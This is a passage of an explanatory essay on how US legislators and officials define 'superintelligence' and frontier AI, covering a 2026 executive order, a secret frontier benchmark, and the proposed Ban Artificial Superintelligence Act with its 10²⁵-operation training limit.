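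If Congress changed the current definition to require that a system outperform people, laws that rely on the definition might no longer cover, for example, ordinary software for screening job applicants. Legislators would also have to decide which people and which tasks to use for the comparison, which are among the questions that have divided researchers. The order offers little help, because it describes the new systems as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity, neither of which is easy to measure.

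Other officials have kept the older meanings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use the new term only for an advanced language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

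An earlier order, from June 2026, used a test to deal with a similar problem. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, security agencies and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark to determine which systems count as "frontier models", the most advanced kind. This is a strictly operational definition, since a frontier model is whatever the benchmark selects. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their systems to get a particular result, but it also means that a company can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies and has to ask.

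### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal review process is in place. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November elections.

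Applying the limit of 10²⁵ operations requires only counting, not a theory of intelligence. The limit is also low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many operations. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train Astra. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would pass the limit in about 70 hours. The limit is clear, but the number of operations is only loosely related to ability, because a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable system with fewer.

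Reason magazine objected in November that the ban on superintelligence would criminalise AI that already exists. A list of traits can easily have this effect. For instance, OpenAI says Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without step-by-step human guidance. A law that banned every system with that ability would cover Astra, whether or not anyone considered it superintelligent.

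This objection is serious if the bill's supporters mean to ban only future machines, but it does not imply that the wording is meaningless. Critics could not tell that the ban covers existing systems unless its terms were definite enough to apply to them. Supporters might reply that they want to stop some existing systems, in which case the dispute is about policy.

A court could check whether a system has a listed trait without any theory of intelligence, but the choice of traits is harder to justify without one. Anyone who calls an ability a "precursor" is predicting that systems with it will lead to superintelligence, and people once made a similar prediction about chess.
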